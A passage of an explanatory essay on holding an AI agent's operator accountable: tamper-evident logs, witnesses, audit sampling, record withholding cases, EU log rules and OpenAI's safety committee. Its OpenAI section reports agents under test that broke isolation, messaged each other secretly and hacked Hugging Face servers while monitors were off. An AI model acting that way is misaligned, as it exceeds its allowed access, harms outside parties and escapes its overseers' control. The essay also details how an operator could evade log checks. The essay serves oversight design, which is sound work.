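An arrangement fails their test if a party that can cause the action can also suppress every account that contradicts its own and decide alone which account is official. An operator doesn't fail merely because it writes its own log and vouches for it.

The companies' arrangement currently fails because A stores the only log and the contract treats it as the record. The companies could change this by sending B a copy of each entry as the service writes it, or by requiring C's agreement before any account becomes official. Either change is enough by the paper's definition, which seems too generous. If B has an accurate copy but the contract still recognises only A's version, B knows what happened but may be unable to act on it. The companies would do better to make both changes.

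Neither change would prevent A from widening the agent's permissions. If B finds a new permission with no recorded vote, A may have skipped the vote, or the service may have failed to record it. B can't tell which unless it has independent reason to think the log is complete.

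## Keeping records the operator cannot alter or withhold

A can undermine the log by changing an old entry, showing B and C different versions, leaving an event out, or keeping an accurate log and refusing to hand it over. Cryptography is good at exposing altered entries and conflicting versions. It helps much less with events that A never recorded, and hardly at all with records that A won't hand over.

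### How a tamper-evident log works

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

where H is the hashing procedure. If A changes entry 3, the hash of entry 3 changes, which changes the hash of entry 4, and so on to the end of the log. B can keep only the latest hash and still notice a change anywhere before it. But to confirm that one old entry is present, B has to recompute every hash from that entry onwards, which is tedious in a log with a million entries.

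A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. In the tree for eight entries below, H6 is the hash of entry 6, and H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 together.

```
                    root
                 /        \
          H1234              H5678
          /   \              /   \
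       H12     H34        H56     H78
       / \     / \        / \     / \
     H1  H2  H3  H4     H5  H6  H7  H8
```

Suppose entry 6 records a change to the agent's permissions, and B wants proof that it is in the log. A sends B an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes H5, H78 and H1234. B hashes entry 6 to get H6, then combines H5 with H6 to get H56, H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H5678 with H1234 to get the root. If the result matches the root that A published, entry 6 is in the tree. A can't forge a proof without finding different data that produces the same hash.

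Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of pairing, so each proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a public log built this way. The log puts one fixed byte in front of every entry before hashing it and a different one in front of every pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

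A also has to sign what it publishes, or it could later deny having published it. The signed tree head contains the root, the number of entries and the time. B stores each head it receives. A head takes up very little space however long the log is, and it commits A to every entry the root covers.

B next needs proof that A has only added entries to the log. Suppose B kept the head from when the log had six entries. Its root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and A sends B a consistency proof containing H1234, H56 and H78. B combines H1234 with H56 to recover the old root, then uses all three hashes to compute the new one. If both results match the heads that A signed, the first six entries haven't changed. If A had rewritten entry 2 since then, H1234 would be different, and no hashes that A could find would produce both roots. A consistency proof for the million-entry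 log needs at most 21 hashes.

None of this tells B whether an entry is true, or whether it should worry anyone. Somebody still has to read the log.

### Showing different logs to different people

A could pass all these checks and still deceive both B and C by keeping two versions of the log, known as a split view. In C's version, entry 6 records that the agent may now delete B's files, while in B's version it records a new time for the nightly backup. Each version is a proper Merkle tree that only grows, so every proof that B or C requests will succeed.

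B and C can expose it by comparing heads. If each holds a head for eight entries signed by A, and the roots differ, they have proof of the deception that A can't disown. If their heads cover different numbers of entries, they can ask A for a consistency proof, which A won't be able to supply. They have to compare heads over a channel that A doesn't run, but an hourly email would do.

Arrangements with many outside parties, or with parties who don't talk to each other, can use witnesses. A witness is an independent organisation that receives each new head, checks that it extends the last one it saw, and signs it. Everyone else accepts only heads with enough witness signatures. If a head needs signatures from two of three witnesses, any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so A can get two conflicting heads accepted only if some witness signs both. With n witnesses and a threshold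 of w, any two sufficient groups share at least 2w − n members. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, A would need at least three dishonest witnesses.

Witnesses handle only hashes, so they don't need to see what the agent did. Each witness must be in a separate trust domain, so three witness programs in A's cloud account would count as one.

A could also stop sending heads to B, leaving B with an old but valid view. The companies should therefore agree a schedule and treat a late head as a fault. Laurie and colleagues similarly advise readers to treat it as misbehaviour if new entries stay unavailable for an extended period.

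### Certificate Transparency

The web already runs logs of this kind on a large scale. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's web address to its public key. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can sign certificates that browsers trust. If one of them issues a false certificate for the bank, an attacker can use it to impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to record the certificates they issue in public logs, where the bank, or a monitoring service it hires, can look for any it didn't request. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, cites the case against the authority Symantec, in which investigators found several rogue certificates in the logs.

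Browsers discourage authorities from keeping false certificates out of the log. When an authority submits a certificate, the log operator returns a signed promise to add it to the tree within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. The major browsers reject any certificate that comes without at least two such promises. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but it is of little use for attacking people who use those browsers.

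However, a log operator working with a dishonest authority could sign a promise to add a certificate and never add it. A browser could catch this by taking the promise back to the log and demanding an inclusion proof. None of the browsers that Treitz examined does so itself, partly for speed and partly because the request would reveal to the log operator which site the user was visiting. As a partial substitute, Chrome users who opt in send Google a random selection of the promises they have received, and Google checks those against the logs.

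Treitz used an automated proof tool to work out whom each version of the system still has to trust. In plain Certificate Transparency, one dishonest log operator can hide a false certificate from an honest monitor, and nobody gets the blame. Checking promises against the log removes the need to trust its operator, provided that somebody trustworthy does the checking. Comparing heads has a more limited effect. It reveals that the operator has shown different logs to different people, but the monitor never sees the missing certificate, so it can't tell whether the certificate was false or who issued it. (These are results about a mathematical model, and the favourable ones cover only the certificates that somebody actually checks.)

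B and C face the same limitation. If they compare heads and find a split view, they know that A hid something, but they can't learn what the agent did without a copy of the missing entry. They should therefore keep the entries they receive as well as the heads.

The checker may also fail to act. In Treitz's model, a dishonest monitor can receive a false certificate and ignore it, and nobody else can tell whether it ignored the certificate or never got it. Treitz sketches, but does not fully develop, a remedy in which the monitor must sign a receipt for what it has seen. For the companies, C's log reader could sign for each batch of entries it receives. If C later claims that nobody told it about a new permission, B can produce the signed receipt.

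### Events that never reach the log

The checks so far cover only entries that A made or promised to make. If A's engineer edits the permissions file by hand and records nothing, every head stays consistent and every proof succeeds. To check that the log is complete, B and C need evidence, independent of A, of what happened. There are four main ways to get it.

| Remedy | What it can catch | How A could still hide an event |
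|---|---|---|
| Another party runs a gateway | Any command that passes through it | Use a route that avoids the gateway |
| Each participant signs its own records | An event that involved A and somebody else | Act entirely within its own systems |
| Affected parties get receipts | An entry that A acknowledged and then left out | Act without issuing a receipt |
| The parties match counts | A difference between the number of events and of entries | Supply both counts, or add a harmless entry for each one it removes |

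A gateway is usually the strongest of these. C could require every command from the agent to its database to pass through a server that C runs, which would log each command before letting it through. An unlogged command would then have no effect, which copies the useful feature of Certificate Transparency. But if the gateway breaks down, the agent can't repair C's database until somebody fixes the gateway. The gateway also gives C a way to block repairs to its database, whatever the contract says about votes.

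The gateway won't record anything that stays on A's machines, such as an edit to the agent's instructions or a second copy of the agent running for A's benefit. To detect these, B and C would need some way to check what A's servers are running. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, can help. Before relying on a gateway, B and C should also mark which routes on their list of routes to each action bypass it.

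*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, and signed records from each participant are central to it. The paper, written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, describes a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation logs its own agents properly but nobody can join the logs together afterwards. The repair agent could easily cause this. A's log might record that the agent patched C's payment code at 14:02, while C's log records that an unfamiliar account changed a file at the same time, and nothing connects the two entries.

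The framework's remedy has three parts. Every agent has an identity that any participant can trace to a responsible organisation. All participants share a tamper-evident log. Each participant signs the part of the log that covers what its own agents did within its systems. For A and C, the companies could also number each request and require both logs to record the number. If C's log contains request 5,107 and A's doesn't, the companies know which request to investigate.

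Reid and colleagues say that a signature proves only that the signer committed to the accuracy of the record, not that the action happened. They also exclude cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, which include an operator deliberately leaving things out. So signatures settle later arguments about who claimed what, but they expose an omission only when somebody else recorded the same event. The framework's warning about shared vocabulary also applies. If A's log marks a repair "authorised" when an engineer approves it, and B reads that to mean two companies voted, the log can mislead B even if it is complete and correctly signed.

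Comparing counts takes little work and reveals very little. If C's database recorded 4,812 changes by the agent in March and A's log contains 4,809, three are missing from the log, and C can find this out without showing anyone its data. The first count has to come from C's database because A could make the numbers match if it supplied both.

### How many receipts to check

Suppose that whenever the agent acts on another company's systems, that company gets a signed receipt, and that A secretly leaves 1% of these actions out of the log. B draws 300 receipts at random and asks for an inclusion proof for each. Every receipt has a 99% chance of being in the log, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. B therefore finds at least one gap with a probability of about 95%. In general, if a fraction p of the entries is missing and B checks n receipts, the chance of finding a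 gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Treitz uses a formula of the same form for Chrome's auditing, where p is the chance that a browser checks a given certificate and n is the number of browsers that receive a false one.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the same arithmetic in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to test whether a storage company still has its customers' files. If the company has damaged 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of detecting the damage. The number of checks needed depends on the share of blocks damaged and hardly at all on the size of the file.

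Random checks are unlikely to find small gaps, however. If A leaves out one action in 10,000, then 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it, and that action may be the reason A tampered with the log. Ateniese and colleagues deal with small losses by having the customer add redundant data, encrypted and shuffled, before handing over the file. The customer, who holds the keys, can then rebuild a few missing blocks, while the storage company can't tell which blocks it would have to damage together to prevent this. Redundant data doesn't help with an event that A never recorded, because there is nothing to rebuild it from.

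B can often check every receipt, since a million inclusion proofs of 640 bytes each come to about 640 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle. B needs to sample only when a person has to do the checking, for example when a programmer compares the log's description of a repair with the code the agent changed. Even then, B should check every entry about permissions, updates, stops and restarts, and sample only the routine repairs.

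The 95% also depends on A being unable to predict the sample. If A knows which 300 receipts B will check, it can keep those entries and omit any others, and B has no chance of finding a gap. B might reveal the sample without noticing, perhaps by always checking the first week of the month or only C's receipts. Ateniese and colleagues assume that an attacker generally knows the auditor's strategy and adapts to it. B can safely announce that it will check 300 random receipts a month, as long as it draws them only after A has signed the head for that month. If B draws them earlier, A can add the missing entries before signing.

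Actions without a receipt cause a worse version of the same problem. If A can switch off receipts for a job, B's sample will never include that job, however many receipts B checks.

A may also decline to answer. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) points out that log operators have an incentive not to respond to auditors who are gathering proof that an entry is missing. The companies' contract should therefore count a request as a failed check if it goes unanswered for, say, 24 hours.

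### Records that exist but stay with the operator

A complete, unaltered log is no use to B and C if only A has it. This happened to the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

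Tesla normally receives a data package, or snapshot, from a car after an accident. A 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out Tesla's account of how it stores them. Its system indexes each snapshot by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, then separates the files and stores them under a second number that identifies the trip. Tesla can search for a crash by either number.

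Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla told the plaintiffs it didn't have the data from the crash. The plaintiffs hired a hacker to decode a chip they had recovered from the car. According to further reporting by the pair, quoted by FlowingData (2025), he worked from a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents and within minutes found the key data, marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot of the crash moments after it happened. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

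Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' expert in accident reconstruction, testified at trial that the car uploaded the snapshot, received an acknowledgement from Tesla, and then "unlinked" its own copy (Electrek, 2025). Unlinking a file generally removes the computer's pointer to it but leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them, which would explain why there was still data to recover.

So the car held two of the things that B and C need, a second copy of the record and a receipt showing that the operator had received it. The plaintiffs were lucky to have either, because nobody had designed the car to preserve evidence against its manufacturer and an ordinary overwrite could have destroyed both. The accounts of the recovery come from the press and the plaintiffs' side, and they don't establish why Tesla failed to produce the data sooner. The reason matters less to somebody designing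 a log than it did to the plaintiffs, because a careless search and a dishonest one both leave the other side without the record. If A had given B a signed head and an inclusion proof for an entry, A couldn't later claim that the entry had never existed, but A could still fail to find the entry.

In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida granted Tesla's request for summary judgment only in part, and the rest of the case went to trial. In August the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible (Marquette University Law School, 2025), and its verdict against Tesla came to $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). After the verdict, Tesla asked the court for judgment in its favour, a new trial or an amended judgment. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*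 (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom denied these requests in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, and that Tesla was likely to appeal.

In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two experts attributed the $243 million award to Tesla's marketing and its failure to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Both were asked about the missing data, and neither suggested that its alleged deletion had increased the award, so it would be a mistake to treat the $243 million as a penalty for withholding records.

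Courts sometimes punish withholding directly, but slowly. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that a judge in a different Florida case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for deliberately disregarding orders from September and November 2023 to produce evidence. Tesla handed over one batch of 200 pages in March 2025 and another of 5,000, but neither included the reports that the plaintiffs had requested. In July it produced 123,000 pages that did include them, 22 months after the September order. B and C need to learn what the agent did much sooner than that.

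Iran was able to withhold camera footage from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, because the agency had no second copy. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency had cameras at Iranian sites, including workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran began denying the agency access to the recordings. The cameras kept running, and Iran stored the footage, promising to hand it over if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras.

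The IAEA knew which cameras had stopped and when, but the director general later reported to the agency's board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and would not be able to restore it. New cameras could show what Iran built from then on, but not how many centrifuges it had made during the gap. Inspectors could set a new baseline only with considerable uncertainty, which would grow the longer the gap lasted.

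The Iranian arrangement tied the handover of the records to a political settlement, so when the settlement failed, the records were not handed over. A similar clause for A, B and C might promise B the full log once the companies resolved a dispute about fees. Copies should leave A's control as the log grows, before anyone has a reason to withhold them.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs for high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring and some AI in regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, roughly the party that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep those logs. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Both must keep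 the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Both duties apply only to logs under that party's control. If A holds all the logs, only A has to keep them. These articles don't require A to give B and C copies, or require hash chains, witnesses or any other protection against tampering by whoever holds the log. The law leaves the companies to settle by contract who else gets the logs. The Act also may not class a repair agent as high-risk.

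None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A has good reasons not to copy the whole log to B and C, because each full copy is another place it could be stolen from. The log will contain faults that the agent has found but not yet repaired, which would help an attacker. It may also contain C's customer data and the instructions that A's engineers spent a year refining.

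Certificate Transparency has a mild version of this problem, because the openness that lets outsiders catch cheating also leaks information. Its logs are public, and Laurie and colleagues warn that a malicious reader can use them to discover hard-to-find web addresses, some of which reveal what software a company runs. Chrome's auditing also exposes part of the browsing history of everyone who opts in.

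The companies can reduce the conflict by limiting what each party receives. Witnesses need only the heads. B and C could store the full log in encrypted form, with the key divided so that any two of the three companies can open it. B and C must be able to open the log without A, because otherwise A could withhold it as easily as before. A thief who broke into B alone would get only encrypted data.

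Anyone who sees the hash of a short, predictable entry can easily guess the entry. If the only possible entries are "stopped" and "running", they can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and to reveal the number only to people who are allowed to read the entry.

For customer data, Reid and colleagues describe replacing sensitive values with placeholders while separate software keeps the list of what each placeholder stands for. In the companies' log, "customer 4417" could stand for one of C's customers. C should keep the list, since the customers are C's and A could otherwise lose the list when that would benefit A.

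Placeholders also help the companies honor a customer's legal right to have personal data deleted, even though the log can only grow. The companies can keep the data outside the log and put only its hash, computed with the random number, in the tree. If they later delete the data and the random number, the old heads still match, and the log still shows that an entry existed at that time. But A could delete an awkward record and call it a privacy request, so a deletion should need a second company's approval and leave an entry of its own.

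Trade secrets are harder to handle because A usually decides what counts as one, and it could use that power to black out an entry that B and C need to see. The companies could let A mask the details of its own methods but never the time of an action, its type, the system it affected or who approved it. B and C would then see that A changed the agent's instructions at 3 a.m. on Saturday without a vote, even if they couldn't read the new wording. If they needed to know more, they could have an outside evaluator read the entry under a duty of confidentiality. A would have to agree in advance that the evaluator, not A, decides whether the secret is genuine.

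## Giving a board or joint committee its own information and power to act

Good records only help someone who has time to read them and the power to act on them. Suppose A, B and C set up a joint committee to do this, with a member from each company and the right to refuse any update to the agent. The committee meets once a month, A's engineers write its briefings, and A's managers carry out its decisions. If the agent does something odd on the 3rd and A's staff think it trivial, the committee may not hear about it until the 30th, if at all.

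A committee can't veto something it doesn't know about. Besides the right to say no, it needs prompt notice of what happens, staff who work for it rather than for A, direct access to the systems and the people who run them, and the power to give orders that take effect even if A objects. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has strong formal rights, but the events of 2026 show which of these other things it may lack.

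### The committee's rights

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. Under a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The company develops and runs the models, so it is the operator. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board.

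The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization in return for safety commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describe the committee's position.

- The committee reviews the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.
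- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information that its directors receive.
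- The company must supply the nonprofit with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must also notify California before any material change to the committee's authority.

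The approval right may be the most valuable of these. A committee that only has the power to halt must learn about a danger and act in time, while one whose approval is required can wait until it knows enough. The contract that creates this right isn't public, but OpenAI promised to give it to California's attorney general, so he may know which actions need approval.

The chair has a right to only the information that the company's directors receive. If engineers notice something strange and their managers don't tell the directors, he doesn't find out either, and nobody has broken this term. The explicit power to halt covers only releases, but a model can do harm during testing, before anyone proposes to release it.

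### Two delays and no pushback

When the deal went through, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its many other requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused delays, and that there had been no pushback.

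The requests for data closely resemble the tactic that Aghion and Tirole describe, in which an uninformed superior withholds approval until the subordinate proves his case. The tactic worked because the company wanted to release something and needed the committee's review first. Kolter's testimony is weaker evidence of what would happen in a real conflict. If the company didn't object to the delays, they didn't test whether it would obey an order it badly wanted to avoid. The public also doesn't know when the committee asked for the two delays, or why.

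### Criticism and later changes

An update from Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony from the trial transcript and sets out the main criticisms of the committee. It is an advocacy document whose five authors work for two campaigning organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. They still give OpenAI credit in places, and rate it compliant on the committee's power to halt releases.

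Their most easily checked criticism is that the nonprofit's board and the company's board overlap. When they wrote, in September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, each to both boards. By the critics' count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

They also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

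Taylor's answer was about research, so it doesn't settle whether the committee has help with oversight. The company may have lent the committee staff without announcing it. Borrowed staff would save the members time, but they would depend on the company for promotion, which would make it hard for them to tell the committee that the company is hiding something.

The last major criticism is that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has to approve a dangerous test or a contract with the Pentagon. Even some employees might find it hard to tell. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release, doesn't include the committee's power to stop a deployment.

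OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the update in public, but it soon changed one of the things the update criticized. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there from 2017 to 2021, to the nonprofit's board and the committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The agreements guarantee observer access only to the committee's chair, so OpenAI went further than it had to.

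In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A member willing to publish this on the day he joins is probably willing to ask awkward questions in private, but he will still need facts to base them on.

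The *OpenAI Report Card*, another piece of advocacy, from November 2026, accepts that his appointment met a commitment to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year, about six weeks before the deadline. It objects that two out of eleven is still very few. This matters most for the nonprofit's strongest power, removing the company's directors. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, removal takes six votes, and at least four must come from people who also sit on the company's board. The nine directors who sit on both boards also hold most of the votes in any dispute about how much staff the committee needs.

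OpenAI also promised to report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. The first anniversary of the deal passed in late October 2026, and by mid-November no such report had appeared in the news.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The timeline below shows who knew what. Most of the dates come from Not For Private Gain, which took them from OpenAI's own accounts and press reports. The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

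| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages on an improvised board | A team at OpenAI noticed in May but didn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required" | The responders |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it | The staff who dealt with the crash |
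| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | The staff who resumed them |
| 9–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | The public |

The committee's role in these events is not publicly known. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation, but it hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the messages in May, the advice in June or the decision to resume in July. The committee may have known and done nothing, or it may never have had a chance to act.

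People inside OpenAI had noticed warning signs for about two months before the attack, but they judged them unimportant, or at least not worth stopping for. A rule requiring them to report serious incidents to the committee might therefore have changed nothing. A more useful rule would list observable events, such as messages between agents that are supposed to be isolated, and require a report whenever one occurs, whatever anyone thinks it means.

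Such a rule produces many reports, most of them routine. California's attorney general says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A few part-time directors could hardly investigate that many incidents properly, so the committee would need its own staff to sort them. With a full-time investigator, the committee could have asked in May why agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating with each other.

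Direct access to OpenAI's systems might have helped a committee less than one would hope. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the tests involved, so a committee member watching the monitors would have seen nothing from those tests. OpenAI also wiped the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding the crashed server. Access therefore has to come with a right to know which activity nobody is monitoring, and the operator must have a duty to keep a copy before repairing anything.

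### The attorney general's access to information

The attorney general had his own rights to information. In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI agreed to make senior managers available to meet his office every quarter and to give it timely information about the company's operations. In October 2026 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, and on 16 November he sued.

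The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the incidents. OpenAI's own total of more than 80 counts the times it lost control of agents, not successful attacks.

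In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson disputed this account, saying the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and was being singled out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. But B and C have only a contract, and even the state, with a signed agreement and the power to issue subpoenas, ended up in a lawsuit over information about events four months old.

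The suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. The complaint treats the two together as "OpenAI" and hasn't been tested in court, so it is too early to say what the nonprofit is liable for. But the suit is relevant to anyone asked to join an oversight committee, because it shows that an overseer can be sued along with the operator, regardless of what the overseer was told.

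### Hearing from employees

Employees who feel safe doing so can tell a committee things that no briefing will include. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026) reports that the three posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, saying they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator investigating the July incident.

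OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company needs rules about secrets, but if it alone decides what counts as a breach, an engineer who is thinking of calling the committee has to guess whether he will be fired for it. The committee could remove most of that doubt by agreeing in advance that employees may tell it anything.

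### Releasing a model without approval

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, once shared a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for AGI, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model was not a huge risk in itself, but that she worried about the precedent because safety processes have to be reliable by the time the technology is more powerful.

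Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, so her testimony is evidence from one side of a bitter dispute. If she is right, the procedure called for the board's approval, but the technology did not enforce it. Microsoft ran the search engine and had the model, so it could switch the search engine over to the model by itself. In the terms used for the permission service, Microsoft alone was a sufficient coalition for this release.

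Whether Microsoft ignored the board or one of its teams had never heard of it, the model went live because nothing in Bing checked for an approval. A, B and C could avoid this by setting the servers to run only versions of the agent that the committee has signed, provided that A can't remove the check by itself.

OpenAI's present committee may have the same weakness, since it presumably relies on company staff to carry out its orders to halt. Kolter's two requests went smoothly, but with willing staff they would have done so under almost any arrangement.

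### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. This was a complaint about poor information. Nobody seriously doubted the board's legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within a week Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had left the board. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the start of OpenAI's restructuring to this episode.

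The board could dismiss Altman on its own, but to keep OpenAI running without him it needed the cooperation of the staff, who could leave and had somewhere to go because of Microsoft. If the directors had mapped only whose support they needed for the vote, they would have concluded that they could act alone. They wanted a working OpenAI with a different chief executive, and a map of that result would have included several other parties with the power to refuse.

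Former directors testified that they had raised concerns about safety processes, according to Courthouse News. An order to hold back one model for two weeks, or to hand over test results by Friday, is stronger than raising a concern but far less drastic than firing the chief executive. It gives staff much less reason to revolt than a firing does, so a board can use such orders early and often. Kolter's experience is consistent with this, although two unopposed delays are weak evidence.

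Even with smaller powers, the companies' committee should know in advance who would stop or repair the agent if A's engineers refused to. If nobody else can, A's engineers have a veto that the contract doesn't mention.

### Minimum terms for a committee

A, B and C could write the terms below into their contract. Each addresses a weakness in the cases above, and the time limits are only examples.

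1. A reports every event on an agreed list within 24 hours, even if it considers the event harmless. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026 and judged that they didn't need to stop.
2. The contract says which actions need the committee's approval, includes risky tests as well as releases, and is open to everyone who has to follow it. OpenAI hasn't published the scope of its committee's approval right.
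3. The committee hires its own staff from a budget fixed in advance, and A can't dismiss them or cut their pay. There is no public sign that OpenAI's committee has dedicated staff.
4. Committee staff can read A's systems directly and see a list of what nobody is monitoring, and A preserves a copy of any system involved in an incident before repairing it. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the July attack, and a routine rebuild erased the agents' messages.
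5. Any employee may speak to the committee in confidence, and A needs the committee's consent to punish anyone for what they told it. The dispute over the three researchers shows how hard it is to establish the reason for a dismissal afterwards.
6. People who work for A or sit on its board never hold a majority on the committee. Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company they oversee.
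7. The agent's servers reject any version without the committee's signature, and A can't change that rule alone. On Campbell's account, Microsoft could deploy GPT-4 in India without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board.
8. The committee can issue limited orders, such as a two-week delay, and has named people outside A who can carry them out. The board that dismissed Altman had no substitute for the staff who threatened to leave.
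9. The committee publishes how often it has used each power and whether A complied. The public learned of the two delays at OpenAI only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit.

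## Setting terms for outside evaluators

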